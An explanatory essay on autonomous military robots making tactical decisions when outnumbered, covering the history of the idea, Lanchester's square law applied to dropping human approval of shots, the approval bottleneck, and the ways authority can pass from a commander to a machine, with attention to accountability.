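# Autonomous military robots making tactical decisions when the enemy has the advantage, and what this means for command

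## What the idea is and where it came from

Military robots move, sense their surroundings and, in some cases, fire weapons with nobody on board. People steer most of them by radio, but this fails when an enemy jams the signal or the fight moves faster than the operators can follow. Between 2001 and 2003, American military writers argued for letting the robots make tactical decisions themselves.

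Suppose thirty soldiers and a dozen robots hold a road junction. Some of the robots carry machine guns, and others carry only cameras or ammunition. A force several times larger attacks at night and jams the link between the robots and the soldiers who control them. The robots might stop and wait for the link to return, but the enemy would probably destroy them. They might follow a fixed rule, such as driving back to the last point where the radio worked, which would save them but might open the road to the enemy. Or their software might compare the possible actions, using sensor data and the commander's intent, and choose one. The robots decide in the full sense only in the last case, although a long enough list of fixed rules begins to look much the same from outside.

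### The terms

A tactical decision is a choice within a single fight about whether to hold, move, withdraw or fire. A machine "decides" when its software selects the action and no person does, whether or not the machine understands what it is doing.

Command is the lawful authority to direct forces, together with responsibility for what they do. Control is the work of directing and adjusting those forces. *Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Cherry, 2020) quotes the US military's dictionary, which defines the two jointly as the exercise of "authority and direction by a properly designated commander". The joint definition works for most purposes, but command and control can be separated. The lieutenant at the junction can let software steer a dozen robots and still be responsible for what they do. Rules of engagement, the orders stating when, where and against whom force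 may be used, already bind the lieutenant's soldiers, but it is unclear whether anyone can write them so that a program applies them properly.

Under the US definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose its own targets and attack them after a person has switched it on, with nobody needing to step in again. The Pentagon first issued the definition in 2012 and has since revised it. Such weapons are old. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air defence missiles and the Harpy class of loitering munitions, which circle an area until a target appears. Under set conditions, each can fire without a person pulling the trigger for every shot. By 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with an automatic mode under human supervision,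 for attacks that arrive too quickly for a person to respond. These systems perform narrow tasks, however. A Phalanx gun has to distinguish an incoming missile from everything else in the sky, but it does not decide whether the ship should leave.

Writers also sort systems by where a person stands relative to the "loop", the repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. A human on the loop can watch the system and stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody has any part in what the system does after launch. A system can move from one of these categories to another while it is operating. The robots at the junction might begin the night with a sergeant on the loop, watching a screen and able to halt them. The jammer then puts the sergeant out of the loop, though nobody on the sergeant's side chose that.

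Public argument has mostly concerned the decision to fire, and for good reason. Armed Forces Journal's *Who Decides* makes the critic's case that a computer running an armed robot carries out its programming, and will kill where a well-trained soldier would see that it is best to hold fire. The article adds that enemy soldiers surrendered more willingly when they learned that American troops could show mercy, and that stories of merciless machines would have the opposite effect. The first objection is slightly overstated, since a programmer can include holding fire among the available actions, but it is harder to get the software to recognise when to do so.

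When a force is losing, the decisions that matter most are often whether to hold, move or withdraw. These raise different problems from decisions to fire, and the existing rules fit them poorly. The US directive on autonomous weapons, in the annotated text published by the think tank CNAS (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover an ammunition carrier that drove away from the junction on its own calculation, even if its departure left thirty soldiers without ammunition. An armed robot that pulled back might also expose the people beside it without firing at anyone.

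### Adams and the speed of war

Thomas Adams, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, made the early argument based on speed. *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams, 2001), published in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, starts from "human space", Robert Bunker's term for the battlefield that human senses can take in. For most of history, all fighting took place there. Gunpowder only let people throw things harder at enemies they could see and hear. Radar changed this by letting crews fire at marks on a screen. Cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun went further, carrying out whole tasks that had needed a crew.

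In December 2001, ten weeks into the war in Afghanistan, *Aviation Week* printed a summary of Adams's argument, which the forum user I. M. Esperto (2001) reposted. According to the summary, the weapons then in development would be so fast, small and numerous that the resulting battle would be too complex for people to direct. The summary attributed this complexity less to the weapons themselves than to automated information systems. Machines would search for targets, analyse them, help with the decision to attack, choose and release the munitions, and report the results. Adams saw little difference between a machine that assists in an attack decision and one that makes it, calling the difference "a matter of programming".

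The remark is right about the engineering. If a system already finds the target, ranks it and aims, then human approval is one step in a sequence, and a programmer can remove it. But the remark doesn't address authority. Removing the approval step changes who makes the decision, and code can't establish whether anyone was entitled to make that change or who is responsible for the outcome.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, held that technology could only equip the warrior and never replace him. Adams replied that computers had not begun to approach their theoretical limits, and predicted a molecular computer the size of a grain of salt with the power of a hundred personal computers. This reply is weak because the Chiefs' claim was about what machines ought to be trusted with. More processing power makes a calculation faster and cheaper, but a fast machine can still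 be wrong. The argument about human limits, however, does not depend on the molecular computer. If decisions must come faster than people can make them, people will not be making them, whatever one thinks of the machines that replace them.

Adams concluded that future generations might come to see tactical warfare as "properly the business of machines and not appropriate for people at all". Air & Space Forces Magazine was still quoting that line in April 2014, three years after a reprint of the article. Others have since reached much the same conclusion. The American Security Project cites "hyperwar", a kind of conflict with almost no human decisions in the loop, which John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, founder of an AI company, described in 2017. A 2026 essay in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, argues that pairing humans with AI will almost certainly fail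 in high-intensity warfare, however well it works elsewhere.

There is also a sceptical tradition. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, pointed out that analysts had been saying since the 1960s that human performance in combat was becoming less important, and judged reports of human obsolescence exaggerated. Premature forecasts do not refute the argument from speed, but they are a reason to distrust any dates attached to it. The argument did come with dates in 2001. In 2000, the US Senate Armed Services Committee had set goals that a third of deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. Neither goal was met on time.

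### Project Alpha and the force that does not break

Project Alpha came to a similar proposal by a different route. US Joint Forces Command, then the headquarters responsible for changing how the American services fight together, set up the project in early 2002 to examine new ideas quickly, in teams of three or four people. One team studied robots and wrote a report titled *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human out of the Loop*. *Robotics Concepts Take Shape* (Lawlor, 2003), an article in *Signal* magazine, gives the fullest account of the team's reasoning, mostly in the words of its leader, Gordon Johnson.

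The team called its robots "tactical autonomous combatants". It counted everyone on a battlefield as a combatant, including the people who move supplies, so the name covered surveillance aircraft and vehicles that delivered supplies by themselves as well as armed machines. Russ Richards, Project Alpha's director, also included "software intelligent agents", which have no body, in a passage that Bruce quoted in *Small Arms Review*. All of the robots would share information over a network that also connected people. Commanders would give the robots broad mission statements and send them out to work together, and the robots would make their decisions within preprogrammed rules of engagement.

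It is not entirely clear how much of a role this left for people. Johnson told Lawlor that the robots would not replace humans on the battlefield, and compared them to the tank, which armies first treated as a substitute for cavalry and only later learned to use for what it could do. The command's own publicity, partly reproduced in Robotic Nation's blog post *Robots on the Battlefield* (2003), went further and described robots as capable of replacing humans in "many, if not most combat functions". In U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Military Robots of the Future* (2003), Johnson expected the machines to operate "largely autonomously with some limited human supervision". Perhaps the fairest reading is that people would supervise the mission but have no part in individual shots. In one of Johnson's examples, a machine locates a gunman in a city to within one metre and returns fire in a fraction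 of a second. No person could approve that shot in time, so the programmed rules alone would have to deal with any bystander.

The case for these robots rested on how they would behave under fire. They would not get hungry or tired, and they would keep advancing through an artillery barrage, when soldiers would take cover and wait for it to end. Four or five soldiers may leave the fight to help a wounded comrade, but nobody would leave to help a damaged robot. From this Johnson drew the study's best-known claim, that a force of machines would fight on until the enemy had destroyed every one. By contrast, Lawlor reports a general consensus that a human force is no longer effective in combat once it has lost 35 percent of its strength.

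An attacker facing 100 soldiers would have to put 35 out of action, while one facing 100 robots would have to destroy all 100, nearly three times as many. This makes robots attractive to a force that expects to be outnumbered.

It also rests on assumptions that go undefended in the interview. The thirty-five percent figure is a rule of thumb. Units have collapsed after much lighter losses and fought on after much heavier ones, and Richards himself remarked that America's recent adversaries had retreated or given up well short of that figure. A battered unit stops working because it has lost leaders, radios and heavy weapons, as well as because of fear, and a networked robot force that lost its best sensors or its relay vehicles would suffer in a comparable way. Johnson's team admitted that it did not know how jamming would affect the robots, and supposed that some level of autonomy would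 let them finish their missions, as soldiers do when cut off.

More important for the decisions at the road junction, the 35 percent claim covers persistence but not judgement. Human commanders often withdraw at heavy losses because the remaining troops would be more useful elsewhere, or because the position no longer matters. A robot force that simply fights to the last machine never decides whether to withdraw. For some cases, Johnson suggested that commanders could sacrifice robots deliberately. They might send machines to pin down a machine-gun nest while other forces came in from another side, or put them ashore first in a forced landing and accept the loss of every one, since the commander would still learn whether to risk people. But in those examples the commander has already decided that the robots are expendable. The team offered much less on what a robot should do when a plan that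 was supposed to succeed is failing.

Johnson also argued that enemies knew how badly Americans took casualties and aimed to wear down public support through a steady stream of deaths. Losing machines instead of soldiers would weaken that strategy. Robots on the Korean border would force North Korea to decide whether to sacrifice soldiers to destroy equipment. But Johnson said the robots had to be at least as good as humans, save lives by taking people out of danger, and cost less. If they didn't save money, he thought the military should reconsider. The largest technical obstacle was reliable, long-lasting power. The team was also certain that enemies would build such robots, which Johnson saw as a reason to build them first. Richards found the prospect of an opponent willing to fight until everything was destroyed "scary", and he expected all countries to field such forces eventually, at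 which point both sides would have the advantage of never breaking.

### The forecast for 2025

The study suggested that autonomous, networked robots might be the norm rather than the exception by 2025. Small drones did go into mass production, and in April 2026 Ukraine's president said that drones and ground robots had taken a Russian position without infantry. But autonomy lagged well behind. In 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, people still operated every American unmanned system remotely, and the systems could run on true automation only briefly, in extreme circumstances such as a lost link. In 2025 most military drones and robots still needed human control. Joint Forces Command had closed in 2011 in a round of cost-cutting.

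Johnson had blamed slow progress partly on disbelief that reinforced itself. Nobody writes a joint plan for machines they think are impossible, so nobody funds the research that would make them possible, and meanwhile each service builds its own. Separate development is still a concern, and The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* describes a current plan for a single command to stop the services pursuing incompatible systems. Disbelief explains less about the gaps in plans for how robots would make decisions. Project Alpha proposed broad missions and programmed rules but didn't say in any detail who would authorise a robot to act on them, or in what circumstances. A quarter of a century after Adams's article, Deveraux (2026) still identifies the use of lethal autonomous weapons as a gap in US policy, and proposes rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability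 to fill it.

The gap leaves the lieutenant at the junction with two questions. When should a machine make a tactical decision that a person would otherwise make? When it does, where does it stand in the chain of command, and who is accountable for it?

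## Why bad odds push decisions towards machines

The usual argument is that a machine should make a tactical decision when the harm from waiting for a person would outweigh the benefit of that person's judgement. Bad odds make waiting more harmful. But a force can face bad odds because it is outnumbered, slower than its enemy, or out of contact with its headquarters, and advocates of autonomy often treat these as one problem. At the road junction, all three occur on the same night, but they are still separate problems, and dropping human approval helps more with some than with others.

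Even if the lieutenant's radio works and the attackers react no faster than the defenders, the attackers still have several times as many weapons. A robot waiting for permission to fire therefore faces several times as much fire as an equal enemy could bring, and each loss leaves fewer robots to shoot back. Faster firing would help, but so would more robots, better cover or longer-range weapons, without changing who decides to fire.

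A slower force may have as many weapons as its enemy and still be at a disadvantage, because its decisions go out of date before it can act on them. The Center for Public Integrity noted in 2019 that people take about a quarter of a second to react to something they see. A considered decision takes far longer. A missile flying at two miles a second covers twenty miles during a ten-second approval, though the same delay may not matter when the target is a parked truck.

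When headquarters is out of reach, a robot that needs permission to act cannot do so until contact returns, however long that takes, even against a single slow opponent. Jeff Becker, a futurist supporting the US Joint Staff, argued in The National Interest's *How to Beat Russia and China on the Battlefield* that robots in this position must not stop or simply go home, and must be able to "stay in the fight" until the link returns. Besides shooting, a robot that fights on alone for an hour has to choose where to stand, when to save ammunition and whether to withdraw.

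### Lanchester's square law

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out the mathematics of being outnumbered during the First World War, and a Russian, M. Osipov, did so independently at about the same time. Lanchester's best-known equations describe two sides exchanging aimed fire. Side A has A units, each of which destroys α enemy units in a given time. Side B has B units, each of which destroys β. Each side then shrinks at a rate that depends on the other's numbers:

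dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other and integrates to show that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. If αA² exceeds βB² at the start, only side B can reach zero, so side A wins, and the constant gives the number of survivors. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out that if the two are equal, both sides shrink together and neither wins.

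The formula multiplies each unit's effectiveness by the square of the number of units. If 100 units fight 200, and each unit destroys one enemy every 100 seconds, the larger side destroys two units in the first second, or 2 percent of the smaller force. The smaller side destroys one, or half a percent of the larger force. So the smaller force, with half the numbers, loses four times as large a share of its units in the same time.

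Suppose each side takes ten seconds per shot, eight of them spent waiting for a person to approve it. With α and β set to 1, the smaller side has a fighting strength of 100², or 10,000, against the enemy's 40,000. It loses, and about 173 of the enemy survive. If the smaller side alone drops the approval step, each of its shots takes two seconds and α rises to 5. Its strength is now 50,000, and it wins with about 45 units left (the square root of 2,000). But if robots acting alone are only half as likely to hit with each shot, α falls to 2.5 and the strength to 25,000. The smaller side then loses again, and about 122 of the enemy survive.

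The break-even value of α is 4, so the smaller side in this example can give up just under a fifth of its accuracy to fire five times as fast, which is not a wide margin.

By the same arithmetic, the smaller side can also win with the approval step in place. MacKay shows that splitting an enemy into equal groups and fighting them one at a time divides the enemy's strength by the number of groups. If the 100 units catch the 200 in five groups of 40, they win with the same 45 survivors, even while waiting eight seconds for every shot. Choosing ground that breaks up an attack is also a tactical decision, but the lieutenant makes it once, before the shooting starts, and has time to think about it.

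### How well the law fits real battles

The equations hold only if every unit can see and hit the enemy, turns to a new target as soon as the old one falls, and stays equally effective to the end. Nobody can hide, retreat, run out of ammunition or receive reinforcements. If the two sides fire blindly into an area, as artillery often does, strength rises in proportion to numbers, not to their square. A force of 100 then needs only a little over twice the effectiveness to beat 200, and the robots with halved accuracy would win after all. MacKay notes that a small, technically superior force may fight the early part of a battle under something like this linear rule, because it has so many targets to choose from.

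Historical data have not confirmed the square law. In The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), the military historian Christopher Lawrence listed nine tests against combat data and found that none had established it. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tried square, linear and logarithmic versions on daily records from the two battles. None fitted particularly well, and with the right coefficients they all gave about the same result. Fricker had rejected both the linear and the square law for the Ardennes in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998). Lanchester meant the law for air combat, but Horwood, MacKay and Price, in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, conclude from several air campaigns that air combat does not follow it either.

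Iwo Jima is the exception, because *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a reanalysis of the battle in which the square law accounts for more than 99 percent of the variation in the data. Lawrence's claim that no test has ever supported the law for ground combat therefore seems a little too strong. However, the linear and logarithmic versions also accounted for more than 90 percent, so the battle does not separate the laws sharply. Janice Fain, whose summary of the early studies The Dupuy Institute (2018) reproduced, seems about right that the equations may be poor for large battles with long lulls but adequate while the forces are actually fighting.

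*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the gap between the model's results and recorded battles to random effects, and luck would matter more to a dozen robots than to an army. The example still shows that speed can make up for numbers and that lost accuracy can cancel the gain, but because of chance, its figure of 45 survivors is not a forecast.

### The approval bottleneck

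The worked example favoured the side that waits for approval by assuming it had enough people to handle every request. If 100 units each spend four fifths of their time waiting for approval, about 80 requests are open at any moment, so the force needs about 80 people to answer them. Armies want robots partly so they can use fewer people than that.

A person who needs ten seconds per decision can approve six actions a minute. If 20 threats appear each minute, 14 go unexamined, and after five minutes the backlog is 70. Extra robots can absorb enemy fire, but they cannot increase their own side's rate of fire, because one person can still approve only six shots a minute.

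Four approvers could keep up with 20 threats a minute, but Milani, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems for the Land Domain*, a submission to the Australian Army, reckons that an operator supervising five robots can do little else. Milani's plan for a section of eight soldiers puts up to four of them in charge of about 20 robots, and none of the eight takes part in the close combat. A section might accept that arrangement, but it is harder to see how it would extend to "thousands of kill chains", a kill chain being the process from detecting a target to destroying it. Brigadier General David Kumashiro of the US Air Force used that phrase in Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* (2019), where he asked how humans in the loop could comprehend that number of threats, let alone react to them.

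A commander can speed up approval without removing the person from it. If each approval covers a group of five targets, a person making six decisions a minute can deal with 30 targets. But the person is then judging a group that the machine put together. Software can also help people decide faster. Axios's *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) describes a trial in which younger officers working with AI did better despite having less experience. The article also raises doubts about how free commanders would be to reject a machine's recommendation in a war fought at machine speed, and human approval is a weak check when the approver has no time to disagree.

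### The SESU simulations

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the US Army encountered the bottleneck in a programme called System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU), which is now complete. The programme assumed that a unit of about 200 to 300 soldiers would face an enemy that DARPA's *SESU* page describes as "overwhelmingly superior in size and armament". The unit would use large numbers of cheap autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles to destroy, disrupt or delay that enemy.

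In the virtual wargames, real soldiers took charge of simulated robots that could organise themselves, recognise targets and deal with them, but the soldiers kept interrupting. Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* reported how a SESU expert described this at an Army conference in 2020. Sending a person a picture of the target and waiting for them to look at it and press the button took "an eternity at machine speed", the expert said, and "if we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose".

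The article raises two further objections to close control. First, approval requires a network link that can carry a lot of data, because a person deciding whether to kill needs at least one clear picture and often video. An enemy who can jam that link can stop the robots from firing. Second, close control limits the robots to moves that people would think of. Army researchers had run hundreds of thousands of simulated fights, in which the AI found tactics that surprised them. Most such tactics fail, but a few are very good, and a wary supervisor might veto those too.

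A tactic can also succeed in a simulator because the simulator gets something wrong. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) reports that 21 defenders were enough against a swarm of 50 attackers under one model, while about 52 and 65 were needed under two others. In the first model, destroyed drones continued to influence the movements of other drones.

Breaking Defense acknowledged the weaknesses of the SESU evidence. The simulated world was "radically simplified", AI could not yet do the same in the real world, and reporters could attend only if they named no participants. The account doesn't give loss figures, the number of interruptions or, most important for judging the practice, how often the soldiers were right to interrupt. An interruption that stops a robot from shooting at its own side justifies a delay of many seconds. Smithsonian magazine's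 *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* later stated that interference had made units lose to companies with less human involvement. The original account reports no such contest, only the expert's warning.

### The rival who delegates

Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense under Presidents Obama and Trump, gave the best-known version of the competition argument when he asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines make bad decisions, but faster. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, recalled the question in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

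Work's position, or at least his emphasis, changed over time. In 2016, according to the NZ Herald, he said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, and would delegate other authority only where events outran human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He thought authoritarian governments might be more willing to delegate, since weapons that act alone keep decisions in the hands of a few leaders. By 2019 he was asking the Center for Public Integrity "at what point is the human an impediment?" and answering that where people cannot keep up, "you've got to delegate to machines". He had in mind narrow AI that chooses among courses of action for a task people have set (CNAS, 2018), and still did not want Terminators.

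Milani argues that if remotely operated systems beat crewed ones, and fully autonomous systems beat remotely operated ones, then each side's best response is to build autonomous weapons, and a side that refuses is at a significant disadvantage. Lanchester's law shows how strong this argument is, and also reveals an awkward consequence for the weaker side. The table again assumes 100 units against 200, with accuracy unchanged.

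| Who drops human approval | Winner | Winner's survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | The 200 | 173 |
| Only the 100 | The 100 | 45 |
| Only the 200 | The 200 | 195 |
| Both sides | The 200 | 173, in a fifth of the time |

Each side does better by dropping human approval of shots, whatever the other does. This is true even if machines acting alone are half as accurate, which is Work's case of bad but faster decisions. But once both sides have dropped approval, the larger force still wins, only sooner, and no human is checking the shots. An outnumbered force can win by delegating only while its enemy still requires approval, and the enemy has the same reason to drop it.

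The equations also count a bad shot only as a wasted shot, so a robot that fires on a family in a car, or on its own side's ambulance, loses only two seconds. If the harm from those errors is included, the faster side may not be better off, even in narrow military terms. Scharre also warns of an arms race in speed. Stock exchanges have had "flash crashes", when trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could step in. Exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too violently, but nobody can do the same for both sides in a war.

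Smithsonian magazine quotes two sceptics on whether a country that had promised to keep people in charge would do so while losing a war. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, expected partial oversight to "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war". Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, noted that the United States objected to Germany's unrestricted submarine attacks on shipping in the First World War, then used the same tactic against Japan after Pearl Harbor because, he said, "we were losing". This is only one example, but it is a reason to settle the limits on delegation before a war.

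### When approval time is not the limit

The argument so far depends on approval being the main source of delay. If a robot instead needs 52 seconds to find and identify a target, and a person then needs eight to approve the shot, dropping approval cuts the total from 60 seconds to 52. That raises the rate of fire by about 15 percent, but the outnumbered side in the example needed more than a fourfold rise.

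Identification is often hard for both people and machines. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led work on the US Army's robotic combat vehicles, said at the conference Breaking Defense covered in 2019 that soldiers scanning through a gunsight spot only 80 to 85 percent of what is there. That same year, researchers in Singapore had a computer label 1.2 million images in 90 seconds, and it got 58 percent right. That result is a poor guide to current software. But an enemy can use smoke, decoys and camouflage to make identification harder, and firing faster does not solve that problem.

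Weapons can also be the limit. In the simulated swarm battles of *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), defenders whose weapons fell short of a critical range fared as if the attackers were 10 to 100 times as numerous. Firing five times as fast is a small gain by comparison, and it empties the magazine five times as fast. A robot with 200 rounds runs out in 33 minutes if it fires every ten seconds, and in less than seven if it fires every two. If the next ammunition carrier is an hour away, the commander may want the robot to fire less. Over a longer war, Milani notes, Australia would depend on foreign suppliers for processors, sensors and electric motors. Robots also get lost, get stuck and run out of power, probably more often than soldiers do, so Milani suggests that an army facing them might retreat and give them time to fail.

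Weak judgement is the most important limit on machines deciding whether to hold, move or withdraw. Brookings (2020) argues that machines can replace people where a problem is well defined and data are plentiful, which is rare in military problems. It expects AI to increase the need for people who can decide what to predict and how to act on the prediction. Metcalf and Wilcox (2026), both officers at the US Army War College, warn that machines may rush people into decisions that are "tactically efficient yet strategically disastrous". Scharre gives the example of an order to use force in self-defence but not to start a war. A soldier can work with such a vague order, but Scharre is not sure that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way.

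Withdrawal decisions are also rare, with perhaps two or three in a night when a robot may fire hundreds of times. With a working radio, the lieutenant at the junction has time to spend thirty seconds on each, however outnumbered the force is. The case for letting a machine decide therefore rests mainly on the loss of the radio link, which makes the decision worse as well as more urgent. Kumashiro observed that an AI adviser's value falls sharply once it stops receiving up-to-date data from other units, and the same would be true of a robot. The jamming that cuts off the lieutenant may also block the other robots' sensor reports, leaving each machine to decide using only its own cameras. Unless the lieutenant has settled beforehand what a robot may do in that position, nobody has authorised it to act.

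## How authority passes from a commander to a machine

To authorise a robot in advance, the lieutenant has to settle who sets the condition for the handover, what the robot senses, how its software determines that the condition is met, what the robot may then do, and who hears about it. For example, an order for the road junction might allow a robot to fall back to the next line of cover if it has received nothing from the soldiers for two minutes and its camera shows attackers on the near side of the stream. Under that order, the robot could not go past the bridge, could fire only at vehicles that were shooting, and would have to report its actions once the radio worked again.

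Any of the five can fail while the others work. The lieutenant may choose a poor condition, mud may cover the camera, or the software may mistake cattle for infantry. The lieutenant answers for the order in every case. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) proposes a rule that human responsibility for decisions over the use of force can never pass to a machine.

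Designers can arrange the handover in five main ways. A person can switch on an automatic mode before the fight. The machine can announce an action and go ahead unless someone vetoes it. It can take over under a preset rule when it loses its communications link, or when a critical event occurs. It can also work under a standing grant of authority limited by place, time and target type. Real systems often combine several of these methods.

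### A mode switched on before the fight

The crews of American warships have worked with switchable modes since the 1980s. The Aegis combat system can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* page. Its operators control it through "doctrine statements", which define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions, according to the Navy training text reposted by Integrated Publishing. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, describes these statements as if-then rules about a target's position, course, speed, identity and reply to an electronic friend-or-foe signal. The crew writes them before a deployment, based on what it knows about threats in the region, and should revise them when the ship moves to another region.

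In the early 1990s Aegis had three modes. In manual mode, operators controlled everything. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepared a missile when, for example, an enemy aircraft came within a set range, but an operator still had to press the fire button. In fully automatic mode, used for attacks that left operators too little time to act, the system fired by itself.

The Phalanx gun has two modes. In automatic mode, according to Integrated Publishing, the computer identifies the threat, engages it and assesses whether the threat has been destroyed. In manual mode the operator fires, but only after the computer has identified the threat and recommended firing. The computer therefore chooses the target in both modes. *Integrated Publishing's Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* also describes a related ship defence system that, in automatic mode, can fire weapons, jam the incoming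 missile, launch decoys, or combine these responses.

A mode like this works only if someone foresees the attack. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, opens with a fictional strike on a destroyer in the South China Sea. Because the ship is on a peacetime mission, the crew has set Aegis to require permission before firing and has turned off the Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed switch that disables the missile launchers. When the alarm sounds, the crew has less than five seconds to respond.

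The attack is invented, but the Navy does keep a human decision before Aegis fires, even though the system can work without one. Operators told Montgomery this was because they saw the decision to kill as part of the captain's command, and because they did not trust the system enough to leave it alone. They did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interacted, and they knew that weather and coastlines can make radar show false contacts or miss real ones. Better radar and clearer software would help with the lack of trust, but would not change the operators' view that the decision to kill belongs to the captain.

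A captain who is short of time can also delegate to people. Jeremy Robertson, who commanded USS Carney while Houthi forces in Yemen were launching ballistic missiles at ships, told reporters that the crew had only seconds to respond. Task & Purpose quotes Robertson as needing "100% confidence" in the ship's tactical action officers, who can act for the captain. If the sergeant's radio worked, the lieutenant at the junction could also delegate to the sergeant.

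A crew can also leave an automatic mode on for too long. Work notes that Aegis and the Patriot air defence system can both return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby, as in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot some down over Iraq. The mode stays on after the threat has passed until somebody switches it off, which a lieutenant without a radio cannot do.

### Action unless someone objects

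*Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by the Dutch researchers de Greef and Arciszewski, sets out four levels of authority for the computers in a warship's command centre. At the lowest level, the computer gives advice if the crew asks for it. At the next, it compares its own assessment with the crew's and points out differences. At the "veto" level, it carries out the task itself but alerts a person, who may intervene. At the highest, it takes over the task entirely. Navies already use something like the veto level with some human subordinates, through command by negation.

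A veto requires less attention than approval because the person need not answer every request, but it saves less time than one might expect. If the machine waits ten seconds for an objection, an action that the person would have approved in four seconds happens six seconds later, unless the system also accepts early approval.

The machine could instead act at once and report what it is doing, as it does at de Greef and Arciszewski's veto level. A person can then stop only what remains unfinished. Burak Oktenli argues in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that if a system acts by default and finishes before a human can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. Oktenli writes that the commander is responsible for the consequence but "never owned the decision".

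The main weakness of a veto is that the machine treats silence as consent, when the person may be busy, wounded or cut off. In the earlier example, 14 threats a minute were left waiting for approval. Under a veto, the machine would act on all 14 without anyone having looked at them. A pilot who watches an automated function continuously can step in after about a second, but one who is doing something else needs several seconds.

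A veto requires a working link, a person with attention to spare, and an action slow enough to stop. A robot's withdrawal along a road meets these conditions fairly well, since it takes minutes and a lieutenant can order the robot back, but a shot happens too fast to stop.

### Rules for a lost link

Many civilian drones fly back to their launch point when they lose radio contact. A military robot might do that, or it might stop, finish its current task or fight on. Someone also has to decide how long contact must be lost before the robot responds. A robot with a five-second limit may begin to retreat when it drives behind a barn, while with a ten-minute limit the fight may be over before the rule takes effect. The rule also has to cover what the robot does when contact returns, since stopping in the open halfway through a withdrawal could do harm.

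Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a person has picked. Under the 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons, if such a weapon is on an unmanned platform and loses its communications link, it must not engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator" (quoted by Work). It may still finish an attack that its operator has ordered. The restriction doesn't apply to weapons that the Pentagon has approved as fully autonomous, and it doesn't settle whether a robot should hold its position or leave.

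A lost-link rule needs very little sensing, so it is cheap and predictable. But it responds the same way whether contact was lost because of a jammer, a hill, a flat battery or the commander's death.

The extreme case is Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear command system that entered service in the mid-1980s. By most accounts, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the links to the high command had failed, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the missile forces. Accounts differ on whether the system could also have run without the officers. Either way, its designers required an earlier human decision and physical signs of an attack, as well as the loss of contact with the high command.

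### Critical events

Adaptive automation shifts work between a person and a machine as conditions change. In the early 1990s the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues studied it for combat pilots, who have far too much to do at some moments and little at others. In the simplest method, planners define a "critical event" beforehand, and the machine takes over a task when it occurs. For example, all of an aircraft's defences might switch to automatic when the pilot starts an attack run.

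Planners can give the machine more or less authority to respond to a given event. Under "emergency logic", the machine completes the action without the pilot, for example when an enemy missile launcher appears within a critical distance. Under "executive logic", it fully prepares the action but leaves the final decision to the pilot.

De Greef and Arciszewski define most critical events on a warship by distance. One occurs when a hostile missile comes within a certain range and the crew has not engaged it. Another occurs when an aircraft crosses a line called the identification safety range before anyone has identified it. The machine then deals with that one object, as a safety net, and leaves the rest to the crew. It has kept its own picture of the situation all along, so it does not start from nothing.

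Distance here is only a rough proxy for the time left to act. A missile 10 kilometres away leaves 33 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, but only 10 seconds if it flies at 1,000 metres a second.

An overloaded operator could also ask the machine to take over, but de Greef and Arciszewski doubt that this would work, because asking is one more task and the operator would probably neglect it. Designers have tried measuring the operator's performance, heart rate and brain activity instead. But bodily signals lag behind the workload, and an operator under strain may still be doing the job well. Triggering the handover by a critical event avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on the operator's state, but for the same reason it may take a task away from a crew that was about to handle it. The method also depends on short lists of rules, so that planners can foresee what each will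 do. Even short lists can interact in unexpected ways, as the Aegis operators complained to Montgomery.

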